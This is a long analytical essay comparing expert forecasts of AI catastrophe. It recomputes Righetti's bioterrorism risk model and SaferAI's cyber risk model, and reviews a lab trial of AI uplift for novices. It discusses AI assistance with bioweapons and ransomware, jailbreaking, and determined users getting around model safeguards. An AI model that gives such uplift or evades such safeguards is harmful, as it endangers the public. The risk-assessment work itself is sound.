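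The important difference is that the institute asked about an event, while Saeri and colleagues asked how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years. Some of their experts added up the damage from many separate incidents. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceeded the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", which is $100 billion divided by five years. Another made the same calculation for scams. Counted this way, harm can reach the catastrophic level without any single disaster. If the losses reported to the FBI stayed at their 2025 level, they would total more than $100 billion over five years, although AI plays a part in only some of them and the Delphi study put fraud under a separate heading.

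A few such answers could raise the mean considerably. If eight of the 84 experts put all 100 points on "catastrophic" because they believed the threshold had already been passed, the other 76 would need to average only about 13% for the overall mean to reach 21%. Such answers are probably the most important reason for the discrepancy, but the size of their effect is unknown. The researchers chose which comments to publish partly by whether they reflected a pattern among several experts, which suggests that more than one person reasoned this way. Saeri and colleagues have also put their data online, so anyone can count how many answers were close to 100%, although a count would not prove why those experts answered as they did.

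A Metaculus forecast also shows how much a financial threshold can matter. In January 2025, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had a median forecast of 75% for an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is twice as many deaths as the institute's event requires but only a hundredth of the financial damage, and the probability is about five times as high for almost the same date. The threshold may not explain the whole gap, since the forecasters were different and the question specified a malfunction. But it probably explains much of it, because billion-dollar losses are far more common than hundred-billion-dollar ones.

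Setting an exchange rate between deaths and money can avoid some of this confusion. The post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a question on the prediction market Manifold that counted each death as $10 million of damage. At that rate, the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of its threshold of 1 million deaths.

The 21% figure is not an estimate of the probability of mass death, although journalists have presented it as one. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave one in five as the probability that AI would acquire dangerous weapons skills or do harm that "could kill millions". The Delphi experts gave no separate probability for deaths, but the institute's answers allow a rough guess. Its experts gave about 15.5% for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 0.3% for the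 death of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 820 million people. If the probability falls by the same proportion with each tenfold rise in deaths, that proportion is about two-fifths, and the probability at 1 million deaths is about 1.5%. This estimate covers every way AI might cause the deaths, including accidents and loss of control.

The calculation is crude. It leaves out the financial half of the smaller event's definition and a difference of about a year between the dates, and it assumes a steady decline, which may not hold. Still, it suggests that the institute's experts would have given a median closer to 1% than to 20% if asked about a million deaths by 2030.

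### What else separates the two panels?

Some outcomes count as catastrophic on the Delphi scale but would not count for the institute. An attack that cut off power in several countries for a day could match the Delphi description of a catastrophic infrastructure failure even if it killed fewer than 50 people and cost less than $100 billion. Political harm also counts on the Delphi scale, whereas the institute asks about it separately. The institute's experts gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The Delphi data can't show how much such harms contributed to the 21%, because each expert gave one set of probabilities covering all ten kinds of harm.

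Experts may also differ in how much harm they attribute to AI. One Delphi expert, commenting on a different risk, asked whether to rate the total harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The choice matters a great deal for cyberattacks, which criminals carried out long before they had AI. An expert who counted every attack in which AI played some part would give a higher probability than one who excluded attacks that would have happened anyway. The published comments suggest that at least one expert counted every attack involving AI.

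One study reports means and the other reports medians, and this is the easiest difference to test. Anyone with the Delphi data can calculate the median probability for weapons and cyberattacks, which is likely to be lower than the mean of 21%. The institute's medians may hide as much disagreement between experts as the Delphi means do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that such disagreement accounted for roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

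The mean can also be lower than the median. On the Metaculus question, the mean was 64.1% and the median 75%, because outlying answers tend to be low when the median is high. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, compares the accuracy of medians and means on a set of scored questions. The median had a slightly lower error than the mean for superforecasters (0.1110 against 0.1123), and the difference was larger for the public (0.1450 against 0.1586). This is some evidence for the institute's use of the median on ordinary questions, though not necessarily on rare catastrophes.

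The wording of the scenarios explains another part of the gap. The Delphi figure of 21% assumes that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, whereas the institute's 62% comes with no such assumption. The institute's experts gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Delphi figure with pragmatic mitigations may therefore be the fairer comparison, and at 12% it is lower than 15.5%, which removes the logical contradiction. The two figures are still hard to reconcile, because someone who believed both would have to think that more than three-quarters of the probability of an AI-driven harm event came from catastrophes involving weapons and cyberattacks. That would leave little probability for infrastructure errors, transport accidents or any attack that killed a few hundred people.

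The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. People who must divide 100 points among five levels may hesitate to leave any level nearly empty, and someone with no opinion might give 20 points to each. The results fit this somewhat, since even with mitigations the panel gave at least a 5% probability of catastrophe to every risk on the list, including exposure to toxic content and the devaluation of creative work. LEAP's experts gave a median as low as 0.08% for one of their questions, although that was for a much worse event. The format can't fully explain the high Delphi figures, because the experts did distinguish between risks, and one mentioned giving 0.1% to two of the levels. To measure the format's effect, researchers would have to ask similar experts the same question in both forms.

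The effect of recruitment is harder to isolate. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 people whom they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272 respondents came through professional networks or volunteered. If worried people were more willing to answer three rounds of questions, the figures would be too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection bias among the standard weaknesses of expert surveys, along with anchoring and the effects of wording. LEAP could have the same problem, because returning to the same people preserves any bias in how the institute chose them.

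Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. In LEAP, however, superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than experts did, so the pattern does not hold for every kind of harm. A panel of superforecasters would therefore not necessarily have lowered every Delphi figure. Nobody has put the same questions to both panels, so the published data can't be used to separate the effect of who was asked from the effect of how the questions were worded.

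Timing makes the gap harder to explain. The Delphi experts finished in November 2025, and the LEAP forecasters answered in May and June 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model. Some forecasters took this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. If the news affected the LEAP estimates, it probably raised them.

Incentives for accuracy could matter in principle, because people may forecast more carefully when they know someone will check their answers. Saeri and colleagues describe no reward for accuracy, though rewards can do little for a forecast about 2050. A more important difference between the panels is whether anyone will be able to score their forecasts. Anyone will be able to check LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime in 2026 against the FBI's next annual figures. The experts' median forecasts were $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid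 progress. Good results would be modest evidence of skill at predicting catastrophes. The Delphi forecasts will be much harder to score because they cover ten kinds of harm, with no agreed rule for adding up losses. Two fair-minded judges in 2030 could therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

### Why the 24 Delphi figures cannot be added up

Under business as usual, 18 of the Delphi study's 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and the other six had more than 5%. These probabilities add up to at least 210%, so someone who held all these beliefs would expect, on average, at least two of the risks to lead to catastrophe by 2030. That is a startling number for the next five years, and another reason to suspect that many of the experts had something milder in mind than a million deaths.

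The sum counts many disasters more than once. Suppose a company hurries a model to market to beat a rival, regulators fail to stop it, and criminals use the model to shut down the power grids of several countries. That one blackout could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the headings are also causes rather than disasters. MIT's business school, Sloan, describes competitive dynamics as a condition that can intensify other risks, rather than a particular harmful use of AI.

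Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high probability of at least one catastrophe from these figures, because the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The possible range is very wide. If every catastrophe under the other headings also counted as one under dangerous capabilities, the probability of at least one would be 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 of them at exactly 10% and six at 5%, it would be

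1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6

or about 89%. The published figures are compatible with either answer.

Different experts rated different risks. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, for example, while 163 claimed it in the lack of transparency in AI systems. Combining their ratings would therefore not produce any actual expert's opinion of the total risk, even with a perfect correction for overlap. To learn what a panel thinks about the total, researchers have to ask directly, as the institute did with its question about an AI-driven event of any kind.

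## How is the risk of one kind of misuse calculated step by step?

When a panel is asked only for the total risk, its answers don't show the reasoning behind them. Two experts might both say 1%, although one expects many attempts that nearly always fail and the other expects very few attempts that mostly succeed. Some researchers therefore divide a kind of misuse into factors, estimate each one and multiply them. The factors are usually how many people could attack, what share of them would try in a given year, what share of attempts would succeed, and how much harm each success would do.

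Suppose 1,000 people have the skills for some crime, 1 in 100 of them tries it each year, 1 in 20 attempts succeeds, and each success causes $10 million in losses. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 × $10 million, or $5 million a year. If an AI system doubled both the number of capable people and the success rate, the expected loss would rise to $20 million a year.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this method to epidemics that lone attackers start on purpose. Righetti wrote the report for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. AI companies already test whether their models can help with dangerous biology, but the scores don't measure risk. Righetti wanted to know how much more likely an epidemic would become if a model passed a given test.

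Righetti defines a lone attacker as one person or a group of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These definitions leave out states, larger groups, agents that don't spread from person to person, and laboratory accidents, so a low result would not mean that biological misuse as a whole is unlikely. Righetti accepts this and suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least capable attackers today, which leaves AI the most room to help them.

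### The six factors

The factors spell ALORED:

- A, actors: the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment;
- L, laboratory success: the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- O, operational success: the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as avoiding the police;
- R, radicalization: the probability that such a person spends at least a month of a given year trying to cause an epidemic;
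- E, escalation: the probability that the virus, once released, kills more than 10,000 people;
- D, damage: the number of deaths if it does.

The product of the first five factors is the expected number of epidemics a year. When that number is very small, it is nearly equal to the probability of at least one epidemic that year. Multiplying by D gives expected deaths a year, which are an average over possible futures. For example, a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people gives 10,000 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

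Righetti made separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The number of people in each group is the easiest factor to estimate. He started from US statistics on degrees, adjusted them for age, wealth and outdated skills, and scaled them up to the whole world.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources. Nobody had yet published a trial, so he drew on an earlier panel, a Forecasting Research Institute survey and error rates in other technical work. He also concluded from past terrorist plots that about half of attackers give up with each doubling of the time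 required, using diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions as a rough check. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last for three months and 8% for a year. AI that helped only the most persistent novices would therefore add little to the total.

Operational success is not independent of success in the laboratory. Someone skilled and patient enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably also better than average at avoiding detection, so multiplying two average rates would give too low an answer. The right factor is the chance of operational success among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. After several reviewers of an early draft pointed this out, Righetti raised his estimates by judgment rather than adding a formula for the correlation. His comparisons allowed a wide range of estimates. Of 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War,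 only two led to an injury or death, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded.

The estimate of how many people radicalize is largely a guess. Over 30 years, Righetti counted about two STEM graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. As a comparison from ordinary political violence, he uses plots against US presidents, which occur at a rate of about 0.1 per million Americans a year. Public records also miss plots that police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Known US cases involving the poison ricin average about one every three years, yet some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. His reviewers also disagreed about whether a technical education makes people more or less likely to turn to terrorism. Righetti expects further research to reduce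 the uncertainty about this factor less than the others, although governments with secret intelligence may be able to estimate it better.

He estimated a 20% chance of escalation, with a 90% range from 10% to 40%. He got this by multiplying three judgments: a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounded up. He used the record of natural pandemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

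### One row by hand

The report defines O in two conflicting ways. Its summary tables label O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped" and give 67% for biologists, while the text defines it as a success rate and gives 65%. The text's definition fits Righetti's estimates that 33,000 biologists could succeed in the laboratory and 22,000 could carry out the whole attack, since 65% of 33,000 is about 22,000. If 65% were the share who failed, fewer than 12,000 would remain.

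For biologists, the chance of an attack in a given year is then

150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million = 0.00585, or about 0.6%

The table below repeats this calculation for each group. In cells with an arrow, the number after the arrow is for Righetti's scenario with AI assistance.

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Would try, per million a year | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
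| Biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 65% | 0.3 | 0.6% → 1.2% |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.2% → 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.03% → 1.0% |
| All | | | | | 0.8% → 5.6% |

About a fifth of attacks would cause an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.15% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's own results are 0.15% at baseline (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with AI (0.15% to 13%).

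Multiplying the values in the table gives totals close to Righetti's, but the individual rows match less well. For biologists, he reports a 0.35% chance of an attack, while the multiplication gives 0.6%. They differ because he gave each factor a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. His headline figures are medians of the results. The median of many products usually differs from the product of the factors' medians, and some of the values in the table are not medians.

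His range for the number of biologists, for example, is 40,000 to 400,000. He often assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Its median is the square root of the product of the two ends, here about 126,000. The 150,000 in the table is closer to the mean. Similarly, the median for laboratory success is about 16%, not 20%. Using the medians of all four ranges gives 0.38%, close to the reported figure.

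Adding up the groups has the opposite effect. Righetti's medians for the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which sum to 0.5%, but his median for all attackers is about 1%. To see how this can happen, suppose that each of two groups is equally likely to pose a risk of 0.1%, 0.2% or 3%. Each median is 0.2%, so the medians sum to 0.4%. But at least one group poses the 3% risk in five of the nine possible combinations, so the median of the total is 3.1%. In Righetti's model the two effects happen to offset each other almost exactly, which is why simple multiplication still gives 0.15%.

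### How many deaths?

Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). He puts the cost of the extra 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, using a US government value of about $8.75 million per life.

These figures are also medians, although an expected value is a mean. The means are much higher here because a few simulated futures are far worse than the rest. If the results are roughly lognormal, ranges this wide imply means about four times the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. The extra deaths would then be closer to 50,000 a year than 12,000. Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save requires the mean.

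The size of the worst epidemics is disputed. In most of the historical estimates that Righetti compared, the average epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people, but much of that average comes from a small chance of more than 100 million deaths. Without such events, the average falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. The forecasters in the institute's survey, especially the specialists, thought very large epidemics of human origin were much less likely than the historical record implies. Righetti's upper figure of 10 million is a compromise that leaves out most of the extreme tail.

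### What AI adds

The main scenario assumes that AI has passed two hypothetical tests. In the first, a randomized trial, access to AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, a panel of national security judges rated the attack plans that graduates produced with AI as "satisfactory". The scenario also assumes that the AI company has not yet added safeguards, because Righetti wants to show what safeguards would be worth.

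Only one change in the table, the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, follows directly from a test result. The rest are judgments. Righetti assumed that the same AI would double biologists' success rate and help other people too. He left operational success unchanged because he expected better planning to roughly cancel out the lower ability of the additional people who get that far. He doubled the radicalization rate for everyone without a biology doctorate because more people may try something once they believe they can do it.

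The number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members are less likely to try. In the table, biologists' share of attacks falls from about three-quarters at baseline to a fifth with AI.

The result depends heavily on the doubled radicalization rate. If radicalization stays at its baseline rates, the same multiplication gives about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption about motives that no trial of an AI model can test. A standard objection to treating terrorism like the failure of a machine is that attackers adapt to what is possible, which a fixed rate would ignore. Righetti replies that leaving out such interactions could greatly underestimate the risk, and that a simple model at least makes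 the assumption visible. He suggests that later versions use a formula to link radicalization to the chance of success. The result also depends on the rate of operational success. Righetti writes that he raises it to 50% for novices who have succeeded in the laboratory, but his tables use 26%. With 50%, the risk in the AI scenario would be almost 2% a year.

In another scenario, AI also helps find more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes an average epidemic would kill four times as many people.

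### Which factor matters most?

One way to find out is to move a single factor from the bottom to the top of its 90% range and keep the others at their values in the table. For the baseline, this gives:

| Factor | Range | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Radicalization of biologists | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.2% |
| Number of biologists | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.35% |
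| Laboratory success of biologists | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.33% |
| Escalation | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.31% |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.25% |

The assumption about biologists' intentions changes the answer by a factor of 25, and no other factor in the table changes it by much more than five. The size of the epidemic has an even larger effect on expected deaths, since its range spans a factor of 100. Righetti identifies the same two sources of uncertainty. Of the factors in the table, AI companies can best measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. This factor has one of the smallest effects on the baseline, though it matters much more once AI raises it to 11%.

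Factors can also reinforce one another. When Righetti raised only graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. With only their radicalization rate raised, to 1 per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, so history is not enough to determine the yearly chance of such an attack. If that chance were 10%, the probability of 30 years without an attack would be only 4%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. The probability would be 74% at a yearly chance of 1% and 97% at 0.1%, so the record fits these two estimates almost equally well, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

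### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and entered their own numbers. Their median for the annual probability of an epidemic was 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year at baseline to 8,000 with AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, GovAI's web page summarizing the report, gives the reviewers' 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion.

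The reviewers' agreement with Righetti's estimates supports them less than it appears to. The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so his numbers may have anchored them. They also disagreed widely with one another, which their medians don't show. For some factors, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. Three reviewers questioned whether AI would increase radicalization at all, and one of them called such an increase too speculative. Five doubted that operational success was a useful factor.

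Another objection to any calculation of this kind is that the product may be too low. People who estimate a long chain of steps may forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have succeeded, and they may hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and, after they had seen the product of their estimates, asked them for an overall estimate that could differ from it. Several gave a different figure, though on the whole the product was close to their final view.

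A risk of 1% a year is about 5% over five years, well below the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, even though Righetti's threshold is only 10,000 deaths and his scenario assumes AI that passes both tests without safeguards. The two figures are compatible only if most of the panel's 21% comes from other kinds of attack.

### Estimating cyber risk from benchmark scores

Cyberattacks are so common that researchers have many more past cases to work from, and can check their predictions much sooner. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method they developed at SaferAI, an organization that works on the management of AI risks. For cybercrime, the calculation is

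expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Because the four factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. If AI raised the number of attackers by 30%, attempts by 20%, the success rate by 40% and the damage by 20%, expected damage would be 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.4 × 1.2, or about 2.6 times as high.

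*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In one, moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steal its files, lock the originals and demand a ransom. The researchers favored common and realistic attacks and included only those in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the nine scenarios are not a representative sample of all cybercrime.

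To estimate the probability of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and the probability of each step assumes that the step before it has succeeded:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance for every step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. For example, a hacker who has got into a network is likely to be good at moving around inside it. The method doesn't capture partial success, such as getting in but leaving traces that make a later step harder. Murray and colleagues acknowledge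 this and leave it to future work.

The baseline describes attackers who gain little or nothing from AI. The researchers based it on police and company data, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely, and had one specialist review each scenario. Good data are scarce because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

The next step is to turn a model's test scores into numbers for the factors. The researchers used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, made up of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, made up of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step using an AI system that can do every task up to a certain difficulty. The answers give an estimated risk for any score, including scores that no model has reached. Some of the links between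 scores and factors are weak. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

Finally, a simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, so if that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the run reflects that. The simulation then pools the runs from all the experts.

### Results for ransomware

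The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Over two rounds, with a discussion in between, they estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies. The model has ten factors with five levels of difficulty each, so a full set of answers required up to 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. Human experts estimated uplift for this scenario only, because covering all nine this way would have taken far too long. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

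The researchers also had the language model make estimates for the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the humans' estimates. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Both sets of estimates showed AI increasing the danger to small companies. But the differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the humans' figure for the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

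The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Estimates far from the group's average did not reliably come with wide ranges, which suggests that some of the experts were overconfident. Nobody knows which of the two groups is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues concede that if the humans are closer, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

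In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most for amateur phishing. Risk rose further at the highest level, where AI can do every task on both benchmarks. Newer models are well beyond the October 2025 level, so the higher estimates may now be more relevant. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

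In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the language model predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the reduction appeared only because of the method. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the average even when nothing about the attack has changed. Suppose that, at baseline, an attack is equally likely to cost $1 million, $2 million or $30 million, an average of $11 million. If the language model keeps the middle value but narrows the possibilities to $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million.

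### What the cyber models leave out

Two assumptions push the models' estimates up. The first is that defenses stay the same while attackers improve. In reality, companies will use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, and criminals will change their methods in response. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster, and that others can add defenses to the models later. The second assumption is that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues could easily have included the chance of getting past a company's safeguards, but they left it out because determined users could still get around the safeguards of even the leading AI systems.

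Leaving out attacks lowers the estimates. The nine narrow scenarios cover only part of the total risk of cybercrime, and the method has particular trouble with attacks that nobody carries out today. If amateurs never attack nuclear facilities, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. Murray and colleagues accept that a new kind of attack would need a different approach. This is a serious gap in estimating catastrophic risk, because catastrophes may well come from attacks without a precedent.

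The researchers present their figures as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue for publishing them anyway because others can then identify exactly what they disagree with. Murray and colleagues argue in the methodology paper that a forecast of ten times the damage is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If yearly losses stay flat, the researchers will know that something in the model needs correcting. Righetti's model can't be tested this way within a useful time, because even at the rate in his AI scenario, the probability of a decade without an attack is more than 50%.

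The cyber results also differ from the expert panels' forecasts because they are expected losses. A scenario that costs $1 billion every year has the same expected loss as a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion attack, but only the $100 billion attack could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a single event. Murray and colleagues note that rare, extreme losses may account for much of the total, that experts find them hard to estimate by intuition, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount. They propose modeling the extremes separately. Without that modeling, their results can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

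## How does evidence about AI assistance change the estimates?

Righetti had little evidence on how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory, because nobody had yet published a trial. Researchers ran one in the summer of 2025, and a group of forecasters estimated the risk of a deadly epidemic before and after they learned the result. Their answers show how much estimates of catastrophe can change with evidence about uplift, the increase in a person's ability from having access to AI.

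### A forecast that depended on a test score

The estimate first appeared in July 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

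The institute then described 13 capabilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. On that assumption, the experts' median forecast rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

Most participants did not expect AI to do this well until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched the top team by April 2025. This condition was therefore met before the institute had published the participants' answers.

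An overall forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts with and without the capability. Someone who put the annual risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must therefore have thought the capability at most 20% likely, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If this person then learns that o3 has the capability, and learns nothing else, they should raise their forecast to 1.5%. That change doesn't imply that the risk was 1.5% a year all along.

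However, someone who expected AI to pass the test in 2032 may have pictured a system that could also guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. If a model passes in 2025 without that ability, this person learns that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they supposed. The institute did ask participants to imagine a model from early 2026, but it is hard to imagine a distant technology arriving next year without also imagining the other advances expected to come with it.

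Forecasters surveyed later do not seem to have given higher estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey by the institute, which began after the o3 result was public. The median estimate for almost the same event was again 0.3%. The participants were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the o3 result, but a fivefold increase should have been visible in the median.

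The first survey also covered safeguards. The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and kept the weights private, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. The lower forecast assumes that attackers can't switch to a comparable model with public weights, whose safeguards they could remove.

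These figures all cover accidents as well as misuse. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones. The institute's post on the first survey uses the term without defining it, presumably in the same sense. Combining the two risks can hide a large change in the risk of misuse. Suppose accidents account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% risk, and AI has no effect on them. If the total rose to 1.5%, the risk from deliberate attacks would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3%, a thirteenfold increase. But AI might also cause more accidents by encouraging inexperienced people to work with dangerous viruses, in which case the increase in misuse would be smaller.

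### A trial in a real laboratory

A model's high score on a written test doesn't show that it can help someone with no lab experience do lab work. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effect on biology, tested directly whether models can provide that help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The trial ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Participants received goals but no instructions,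 and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%).

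This result is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded in total. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62.

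The trial's result is more informative about AI's absolute effect than its relative effect. A standard calculation from the two success rates gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. Righetti's AI scenario assumed a 10-point increase for science graduates on a similar but harder job. The trial is therefore some evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of his scenario, though it can't rule out that they doubled a small number of successes.

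The partial results favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned only after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

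The models were least useful for choosing and assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so low use alone does not explain the result.

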